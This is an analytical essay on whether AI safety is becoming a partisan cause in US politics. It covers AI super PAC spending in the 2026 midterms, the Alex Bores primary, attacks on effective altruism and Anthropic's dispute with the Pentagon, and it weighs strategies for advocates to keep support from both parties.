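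Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and the Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, launched Public First Action to oppose it. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. Public First Action, the parent group, is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, announced a $20 million gift in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Gage puts Anthropic's gifts by November at $40 million.

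Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. Such a condition matters less than it seems to, because the group can use that money to pay for its other work and spend other donors' money on candidates.

The networks disagree less about preemption than they appear to in their advertisements. Public First Action has fought attempts to override state laws, but Carson, in an article on Ted Lieu's House website, calls preemption "natural" if Congress first passes comprehensive rules.

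Voters would struggle to learn any of this from the campaigns. The Texas Tribune found that AI super PACs with generic names ran advertisements in Texas that never mentioned AI. A Republican who saw one would not have learned that an AI company's money was involved, or which side of the argument the company was on.

### How much each side spent

Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million up to 6 November, $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that favour regulation. She took the figures from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication that covers AI. But Hashim and Irwin (2026), who write for Transformer, had already reported a higher industry figure in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, which put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million by mid-October.

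The discrepancy seems to arise because Gage left out money spent opposing a candidate. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which covers federal filings up to 11 November, shows that Think Big and American Mission spent $27.9 million supporting candidates and another $8.2 million opposing one. With the second sum included, the industry's side spent at least $36 million and the total comes to about $80 million, close to the $79 million that Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, takes from a different tracker.

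Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, gives a slightly higher figure for the safety side, $48 million by mid-October. Her total includes donations from individuals as well as groups, so it does not contradict Gage's. She does not break the total down by party, but the filings allow this for the two main networks. The last column of the table excludes spending for and against Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate in New York. The table leaves out Building the Future, which PaidForPolitics does not list.

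| Committee | Network | Contests | Spent | Without Bores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Democratic | $19.7 million | $11.5 million |
| American Mission | Leading the Future | Republican | $16.3 million | $16.3 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | Public First | Democratic | $18.9 million | $3.9 million |
| Defending Our Values | Public First | Republican | $7.9 million | $7.9 million |

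About 70% of spending by Public First, the safety network, went to Democratic contests, compared with 55% of Leading the Future's. The difference comes entirely from Bores's race. Without it, Public First put a third of its money into Democratic contests and Leading the Future about two-fifths. An earlier count in Citation Needed's *Public First* shows the same pattern, with Bores receiving more than half of the network's spending.

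Other committees supplied the remaining $18 million or so on the safety side. Two of them, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, have no Republican arm. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from technology workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together's leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign.

Donors gave more than was spent on candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups tied to the industry, including Anthropic's. It concludes that the industry supports sympathetic candidates whatever their party.

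### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores, a state assemblyman, co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. He then ran to replace Jerry Nadler as the member of Congress for the 12th district, which covers the middle of Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary on 23 June 2026 would almost certainly decide the winner.

Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. One early advertisement warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" (WYSU, 2026). Public First and other groups that favour regulation spent about $19 million supporting him.

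Neither side got the result it wanted. Public First spent over half its election budget, but Bores, the candidate it backed, lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, but Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI policy, and in the autumn he endorsed aggressive federal regulation. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, quotes Lasher telling the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

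Leading the Future may not have caused its target's defeat. Lasher was the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had given $10 million to help him. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a left-of-centre technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted legislators to know it would attack them if they regulated AI without the industry's approval, Public First wanted them to know it would defend them, and legislators who watched this race could reasonably have believed both.

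None of the $27 million could help a Democrat beat a Republican, since both leading candidates were Democrats. But Public First's best-known candidate was now a Democrat who had written a law for a Democratic state. Opponents could easily cite that candidate to call the network an arm of the party, even though Leading the Future had spent more than Public First in Democratic contests.

### What happened in November

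Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. Leading the Future backed Republicans in three competitive general-election races, and all three lost. Its largest expenditure was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Graham, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline", lost to Annie Andrews, the paediatrician 314 Action had worked with.

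Public First's results split by party. Gage lists four Democrats it supported who won House seats, including Scott Wiener, the author of California's vetoed SB 1047. Four of its Republican House candidates lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida's 25th district, the safety money was on the Republican side. The safety network supported Scott Singer, while Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won.

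Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed candidates instead of promoting them, and all their general-election targets lost. Gage counts this as 11 for 11, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were ten targets, nine of them Republicans. She warns that the effect of their money is hard to separate from that of the national swing to the Democrats. The same caution applies to Public First, whose candidates won and lost much as their parties did.

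A high win rate would not have proved much either, because a super PAC can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half its money had gone to candidates who lost.

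Leading the Future did some of this in Texas. It spent nearly $750,000 on Chris Gober and $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann in Republican primaries in March. Both won without a run-off, and Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concludes that neither race was ever close. The network also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act. His victory would improve the network's record without increasing support for its policies in Congress.

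Money may also influence politicians who are never attacked. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gives to candidates of both parties, told Curi he got involved because he feared politicians would keep quiet about AI if "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" might come after them. Win rates don't measure this silence. White thinks much of the crypto committees' power in Congress came from fear, and that their losses have reduced it.

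The results could make the next campaign more partisan. Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, regretted giving to Leading the Future, and Brockman withdrew a planned second $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected. Hashim suspects the network will return in 2028 with a "much more partisan" plan. If it concentrates on Republicans, AI safety may start to look like a Democratic cause even if its supporters change nothing.

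Some Republicans want to keep AI safety from becoming tied to one party. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Sean Spicer (2026), Trump's first press secretary, urges his party to write Trump's AI accord into law so that it can win back the issue of AI safety by 2028. He is hardly an ally of the safety movement, but he treats safety as an issue Republicans should compete over.

### Bankman-Fried and the movement's donors

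People linked AI safety to Democratic money well before 2026, mainly because of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how time and money can do the most good. Its best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He gave about $40 million in the 2022 elections, and nearly all of the donations he disclosed went to Democrats. A committee he funded spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who lost a Democratic House primary in Oregon.

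FTX collapsed days after that year's elections. Bankman-Fried then said he had given Republicans about as much as Democrats, but in ways that hid his name. Another FTX executive, Ryan Salame, had openly given Republicans more than $20 million. The company's money was therefore much less one-sided than its founder's public record, though few people are likely to remember that. The committee's public statements were mostly about preventing pandemics, not AI. Scribner (2026) writes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Bankman-Fried's later fraud conviction damaged the whole movement's reputation.

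In effective altruism's own surveys, roughly three-quarters of respondents place themselves on the left or centre-left, and only a few per cent on the right. Scientists lean left to a similar degree. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports the movement's largest AI safety funder, Coefficient Giving, has spent tens of millions of dollars helping Democratic presidential candidates.

Anthropic's staff show the same tendency, but less strongly. Public First's bipartisan super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The super PAC passed $3.3 million to the Democratic arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That quarter included the Bores primary, so donors may have cared more about him than about his party. Transformer's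 *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that Anthropic's employees have also given directly to candidates on an unusual scale. Such donations are recorded under the donor's name.

Donors told Curi that party was not their main motive and that they feared the industry would silence candidates. That is believable, given how much Public First spent on Republicans. Guardrails Alliance is more open about its preferences. Its director, Shaunna Thomas, said Republican leaders were at odds with public opinion on AI and that Democrats should take up the issue "boldly". Leading the Future replied that a law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. The advice is sound, but Leading the Future had just spent $8 million against the sponsor of a safety law.

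### The administration's charges

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to get regulations that would hurt smaller competitors. The state laws Anthropic supported apply only to the largest developers, including Anthropic, and not to start-ups. This only partly answers Sacks, because a large company can still benefit from rules that require what it already does. But Anthropic's self-interest cannot explain where concern about AI safety came from. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Anthropic's founders did not leave OpenAI to start their company until 2021.

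Other officials attack the movement's values. In September 2026, after several AI leaders called for slower development, Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, and the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

A Trump political adviser also wrote a memo that circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the adviser accused effective altruists of caring more about foreigners than citizens and more about shrimp than families, and brought up abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried. The article also reports that people in the White House and their allies think Anthropic employs too many Biden-era liberals. A conservative with no opinion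 about testing AI models may well have one about abortion, so the memo gives him a reason to reject AI safety without considering the risks. Phyllis Schlafly's attack on the critics of Star Wars worked in a similar way.

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, have both said that they are not effective altruists. These denials are unlikely to satisfy critics, because Anthropic's early staff and funders had close ties to effective altruism. A better reply is that the warnings no longer come only from people like the Amodeis. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have also called for a slowdown, and Musk spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024. Critics quoted in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) call the attack a distraction from growing public concern. Republicans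 are not alone in disliking the movement, since a Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that its beliefs were "crazy".

Despite the hostility, Amodei still has access to the White House. Within days of the memo, *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Amodei had dined privately with Trump. Nixon's relations with his scientific critics never recovered in that way. Trump may have more use for a company whose models his government wants than Nixon had for a committee that could only give advice.

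### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's most serious dispute with the administration began over military contracts. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions, and in early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

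The courts have disagreed about whether it could do so. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November that a federal court in California had ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The two designations rested on different laws, so the rulings do not flatly contradict each other. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

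Politicians from both parties criticized the Pentagon when the dispute became public. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, accused it of bullying the company, and Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, called its conduct unprofessional. But Tillis was about to retire and had little to fear from Trump, so other Republicans may have agreed with him and kept quiet, or they may have disagreed. The dispute was also not really about AI safety laws, so a senator could want strict testing of AI models and still think a contractor should not tell the military how to use what it buys.

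### Which routes are active?

Four things tied earlier scientists' movements to a party, and all four could do the same to AI safety: endorsements, opposition to a president's programme, a membership that leans to one side and labels applied by opponents. Opposition to the president probably has the strongest effect. Trump has made rapid AI development his cause, as Reagan did with Star Wars, so his supporters can hear any call for a slowdown as criticism of him. His officials' labels strengthen that impression, and the donors' politics make the labels easier to believe.

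Endorsement is harder to judge. Public First supports candidates from both parties, much as the Council for a Livable World did before it lost most of its Republicans. Public First could lose its Republicans faster, because several lost their elections before they could vote on anything. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are more like the scientists who organised in 1964 to defeat a Republican.

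So far these ties are probably visible mainly to people who follow politics closely, since many of the advertisements did not mention AI.

### One company's money

Earlier scientists' movements had no donor like Anthropic. The scientists' movement supporting Johnson raised about half a million dollars, and the Union of Concerned Scientists launched its campaign against Star Wars for $90,000. The physicists who signed the pledge were refusing research money, so their critics could call them naive or left-wing but could hardly say they stood to profit. Anthropic, the AI safety movement's largest known corporate donor, sells the product the movement wants to regulate, so opponents accuse the movement of greed as well as ideology.

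The government can also punish a company in ways that it could not punish the signers of a petition. Nixon could dismiss his advisers, but they still had their university posts. Trump's officials have used export controls and a supply-chain designation against Anthropic, and Curi and Caputo noted that the attacks could worry investors as the company prepared to go public. If Anthropic decided that its political giving was hurting its business too much, Public First would lose a major donor for reasons unrelated to the merits of the policy.

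Public First depends on Anthropic less than its critics suggest. In June it said it had raised $80 million, and Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). But Citation Needed points out that the group's other backers are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot check where the rest of the money came from, and critics can easily treat the whole network as Anthropic's.

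Finding other donors would not necessarily make the movement less partisan. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together do not rely on Anthropic's corporate money, but they have unions, Democratic donors and a Harris campaign veteran behind them. If the safety movement relied on groups like these to avoid Anthropic's influence, it would move closer to the Democratic Party.

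## Should AI safety advocates avoid taking a party's side?

Some AI safety advocates would welcome a closer alliance with Democrats, while others think it would ruin the chance of lasting rules. The historical cases suggest that advocates should stay out of contests between the parties, but need not wait until both parties are equally keen on a bill. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A federal AI law will therefore need Republican support for the next two years, whichever strategy advocates prefer.

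### The case for staying out

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress about it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform, and people start to wonder how real the asteroid is. The essay accepts that AI safety has to be political, since its supporters want governments to license developers and sign treaties. It objects only to "hobby politics", such as advocates publicly sharing their opinions on immigration or the Middle East.

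The argument depends on three claims. A party firmly against AI safety could block new rules or repeal old ones. Hostile companies and politicians will keep trying to make the issue partisan, so maintaining agreement between the parties takes constant work. And a safety advocate who gives an opinion on an unrelated subject drives away some listeners without helping the cause. The essay therefore recommends that safety organisations endorse nobody, except perhaps on AI safety grounds, that their best-known people keep quiet about other causes, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties.

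Some protesters agree. PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, accepts anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reasons. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, used to work on climate policy. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he said that advocates must avoid a partisan split like the one over climate change "at all costs".

History supports the claim about repeal. Republican presidents ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and reversed much of Biden's climate policy. AI safety advocates have already had a similar loss. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Transformer counts among the successes of advocates who worked inside government. Executive orders are especially easy to undo, because a president can issue one without votes from the other party and his successor can cancel it the same way. But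 a party can sometimes pass a law alone, as Democrats did with the 2022 climate law.

The claim about unrelated causes is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. The laureates who opposed George W. Bush partly over Iraq gave Republicans an extra reason to dismiss them. Heninger blames environmental groups for adopting their allies' causes, but the groups may have done so after the parties had already divided. A commenter on the LessWrong essay offered a counterexample, the software campaigner Richard Stallman, who posts about dozens of subjects and is still obviously serious about climate change. His example answers the worry about the astronomer's sincerity but not the one about lost listeners, because a reader can believe Stallman is sincere and still be put off by his other opinions.

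Leading politicians in both parties helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons, but John McCain could not persuade his fellow Republicans to act on climate change. Support from such politicians seems to help most when no large industry stands to lose, which is discouraging for AI safety.

### The case for an alliance with the left

Other advocates want a mass movement, and some look for supporters mainly on the left. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes sending people to town halls, unions and churches, and to movements such as No Kings, which organises protests against Trump. Working with No Kings is plainly partisan, though talking to churches need not be. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, complained that few political leaders were taking a strong stand on AI and said more should.

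Supporters of taking sides argue that a united party can act while bipartisan negotiators are still talking. The Senate's AI safety talks in September 2026 are a good example. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. By September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that the senators might not introduce one before the election.

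The Democrats' victory has since raised their ambitions. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act that summer with Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), she recalls that strong safety and transparency requirements like those in the act once seemed like the most a Republican Congress would allow. She now calls them "table stakes". Her updated bill would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require developers to report near misses, and let the government pause a model if its developer failed to control catastrophic risks.

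But until 2029 a united Democratic Party can move quickly only in the states it controls. The federal version of the argument is about the next president. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* recommends finding and nominating a good candidate. ABC News reported that a Democratic group began a new push in November 2026 to shape AI policy before that election. Trump cannot run again, so both parties will have to choose someone new. Advocates could work in both primaries without having to decide in advance which party will win.

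Those who favour taking sides also say that opponents will call the movement partisan whatever it does. This prediction is often right. Reagan's surgeon general, C. Everett Koop, lost conservatives' goodwill without helping any Democrat. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published a warning about AI that spread widely. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* that David Sacks and others in Silicon Valley accused Coxon of coordinating with non-profits that Republicans see as hostile to the industry. Coxon said he had acted alone. But the experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement suggests that the movement still has trust to lose, and an accusation of partisanship probably does more harm when an endorsement confirms it.

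Some advocates who try to please both parties may water down their warning, which is a further argument against trying, but they do not have to. They can tell both Democrats and Republicans that AI might kill everyone. The LessWrong essay recommends staying silent about zoning, but it does not recommend silence about extinction. The history also does not show that a blunter tone works better. The ozone campaign was restrained and a strong treaty still followed, while the scientists who insulted Reagan's advisers over Star Wars did not win over his party.

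An alliance with the left also has drawbacks. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its profits and stop it from raising electricity prices. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Shakeel Hashim noted that Sanders talked at length about the risk of extinction, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" about deepfakes and electricity costs. Hashim called safety a "very junior partner" in this coalition, because unions and environmental groups have far more members and will get their way when goals conflict. He still thought populism might be the only way to get extinction risk onto the agenda.

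Some people on the left don't believe AI is powerful enough to be dangerous in that way. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes the writer Cory Doctorow calling it "just a word guessing program". Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, attended a march in Britain that Pause AI organised with a left-wing group, and thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb". It adds that Sanders's allies and groups worried about AI risk sometimes support rival candidates in Democratic primaries. The scientists who helped elect Lyndon Johnson had a similar problem, because they had no control over what he then did in Vietnam.

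### Do the advocates' choices matter?

Perhaps neither strategy makes much difference. Voters take cues from party leaders, who respond to industry and to one another. Once an issue is important enough to win elections, the parties may take opposite sides no matter how carefully campaigners behave. The LessWrong critic of Heninger's report made much the same argument about climate change.

Recent events give some support to the view that AI safety can become partisan whatever its advocates do. In early 2025 a federal standards agency told the scientists it worked with to remove "AI safety" from a list of desired skills, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. That June the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. The following year, when New York's Democratic governor ordered a moratorium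 on data centres, a White House official replied that Democrats wanted to "stifle innovation", as Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found the answers strikingly partisan. One Republican senator, Alan Armstrong of Oklahoma, accused some Democrats of caring more about the climate than about winning the AI race, a link to an older dispute that safety advocates could hardly have prevented.

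The older cases mostly support the same conclusion. House members had divided over Star Wars before most of the scientists' campaign began, and agreement on the ozone treaty became much easier once the industry accepted controls. The 1964 election is the exception, because scientists chose to campaign for Johnson.

The best evidence that advocates' choices matter comes from state legislatures. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examined four state laws on AI passed between 2019 and 2022 and surveyed 129 legislators. In Idaho, a Republican sponsored a bill on software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The bail insurance industry, which loses customers when judges release people without bail, helped draft it. The American Civil Liberties Union won over some doubters by describing how another algorithm had harmed Medicaid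 patients. Supporters presented the bill as about government use of technology, not crime, and it passed unanimously.

Colorado's legislators divided by party over a law on insurers' use of AI, but a year later Republicans split over limits on facial recognition. The second bill combined rules for the police with rules for schools, which made it harder to treat as a dispute about policing. In the survey, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, so a bill about the police alone would probably have divided the parties more.

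Jacobson and colleagues concluded that the choices of legislators and lobbyists had created this early agreement. They also found it shallow, because both parties could accept rules that made companies tell people about AI or ask for consent, but Republicans liked how little the rules demanded, while Democrats hoped to build on them. The study covered only bills that passed, so it could not count those that failed because of partisanship, and only about 2% of the legislators invited took the survey. Developers have also become better at lobbying since 2022. The way advocates write a bill can still affect which legislators support it, but advocates probably have much less influence over how a president talks about AI.

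### Practical options

Advocates could keep research and campaigning in separate organisations. The American Physical Society's panel on laser weapons was harder to dismiss because it left arms control to others. An institute that tests AI models could likewise leave legislation and endorsements to other groups. But AI safety is a small field, and its research groups and campaign groups often depend on the same donors. A hostile senator would need to find only one shared donor to claim that the groups aren't really separate.

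Groups that want to support candidates can run paired committees, one for each party, as Public First did in 2026. This lets a Republican accept help from Republicans, but it doesn't ensure that both sides win equally often. Most of the Republicans Public First backed in close House races lost. In *The Flood*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that one large network is easy for opponents to attack, and that the expensive fight over Alex Bores has encouraged politicians to say nothing about AI.

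Leicht would prefer many separate organisations, each suited to a different political camp. A national security conservative might listen to one, and a left-wing populist to another that takes no money from AI companies. The groups could disagree about jobs or privacy while all supporting a basic case for safety. This addresses the problem of trust better than a single network with two names. Its funding is a weaker point, because much of the new money will come from employees of a few AI companies, and journalists will notice if a dozen independent groups have the same donors. The groups could also lobby against one another.

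Another option is to back bills instead of candidates and to insist on sponsors from both parties. Even this can put advocates in conflict with their allies. In 2026 Trahan and Obernolte also presented a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have made the strongest state rules on advanced AI federal law in exchange for overriding many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, rejected the trade and ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who liked the draft, concedes that it would probably have failed anyway, but he fears that other legislators will now avoid proposing compromises.

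The group may have been right to hold out for a better offer. But a group that demands bipartisan bills has to accept that the second party will want something in return, and on AI that has usually been preemption. Having a sponsor from each party also doesn't guarantee that a bill will get a vote. In mid-September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on theirs, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

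The movement could also recruit spokespeople from both parties. Republicans who would ignore a researcher from San Francisco may listen to Chris Stewart, the former Utah congressman at Public First. Former politicians are the easiest to recruit because they no longer face primaries, but for the same reason their willingness to speak is weak evidence of what serving Republicans will dare to support. Spokespeople may also be tempted to promise each party something different. If a group tells Republicans that its rules will help beat China and tells Democrats that they will lead to a treaty with China, both parties will probably find out. Leicht has warned that transparent political opportunism can hurt AI policy with both parties.

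Finally, advocates can work in the states, where a bill needs neither Trump's signature nor 60 senators. Republican legislators sometimes support such bills, as New York's did. State laws can also give Congress something to copy, and Trahan says that California will soon certify the independent evaluators who work with AI companies. The main weakness is that Congress could override state laws. Each new law from a state run by Democrats also makes the policy look more like a Democratic cause. A campaign in a Republican state such as Utah or Texas would be harder to win but would do more to change that impression. Some Republicans there, including Texas state senator Angela Paxton, already want to protect the states' powers.

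### How far the comparison with earlier scientists holds

AI safety advocates are most like the critics of Star Wars in opposing something the president personally champions. But they have evidence of independence that the physicists lacked. They supported a California bill that a Democratic governor vetoed, and some of them ran advertisements against a Democratic congresswoman.

Industry's role is very different. AI companies and their executives fund campaigns on both sides, and several company heads have called for a slowdown. Trump responded by telling reporters that critics of AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". The makers of ozone-destroying chemicals at least had substitutes to sell when they accepted controls. In 2023, Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* predicted that safe AI was unlikely ever to be more profitable than unsafe AI.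 If so, companies will face constant pressure to abandon a slowdown, and advocates should not count on their support.

Experts also disagree more about AI than physicists did about missile defence. A large majority of the physicists surveyed in 1986 thought the Soviets could find a way around it. Nobody has a comparable calculation of how likely an advanced AI is to escape human control, and Second Thoughts points out that AI's risks are harder to measure than global warming. More than 1,000 AI researchers signed a statement supporting a slowdown, but like the petitions against Star Wars, the statement does not show how many would have refused to sign. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade companies to stop making AI more capable or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead.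 An opponent can therefore find qualified people to contradict almost any safety proposal without having to create a group of counter-experts.

Each party is less united on AI than it was on Star Wars, which helps the advocates. Nearly every House Republican voted against even a modest cut to Reagan's programme. On AI, Republican leaders face protests from activists with links to the Tea Party, who have told them to "get their heads out of the sand" about data centres. No Republican who spoke to NOTUS wanted to rule out regulation.

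AI safety advocates may also have much less time. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, but that campaign took twenty years to win its first major law. Many people in AI safety expect systems that could escape human control in well under twenty years. If they are right, a law that lasts only four years might still be worth having, even if winning it meant a loss of trust that took a decade to repair.

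This is the best argument for taking sides, but it depends on when the danger comes. The president who would have to act before January 2029 is a Republican, so advocates who expect a crisis in the next two years have the most reason to maintain good relations with his party. If the danger is decades away, they need rules that will last through several changes of government. An alliance with Democrats makes most sense for someone who expects the critical years to fall just after 2029 and is confident that Democrats will win the presidency in 2028.
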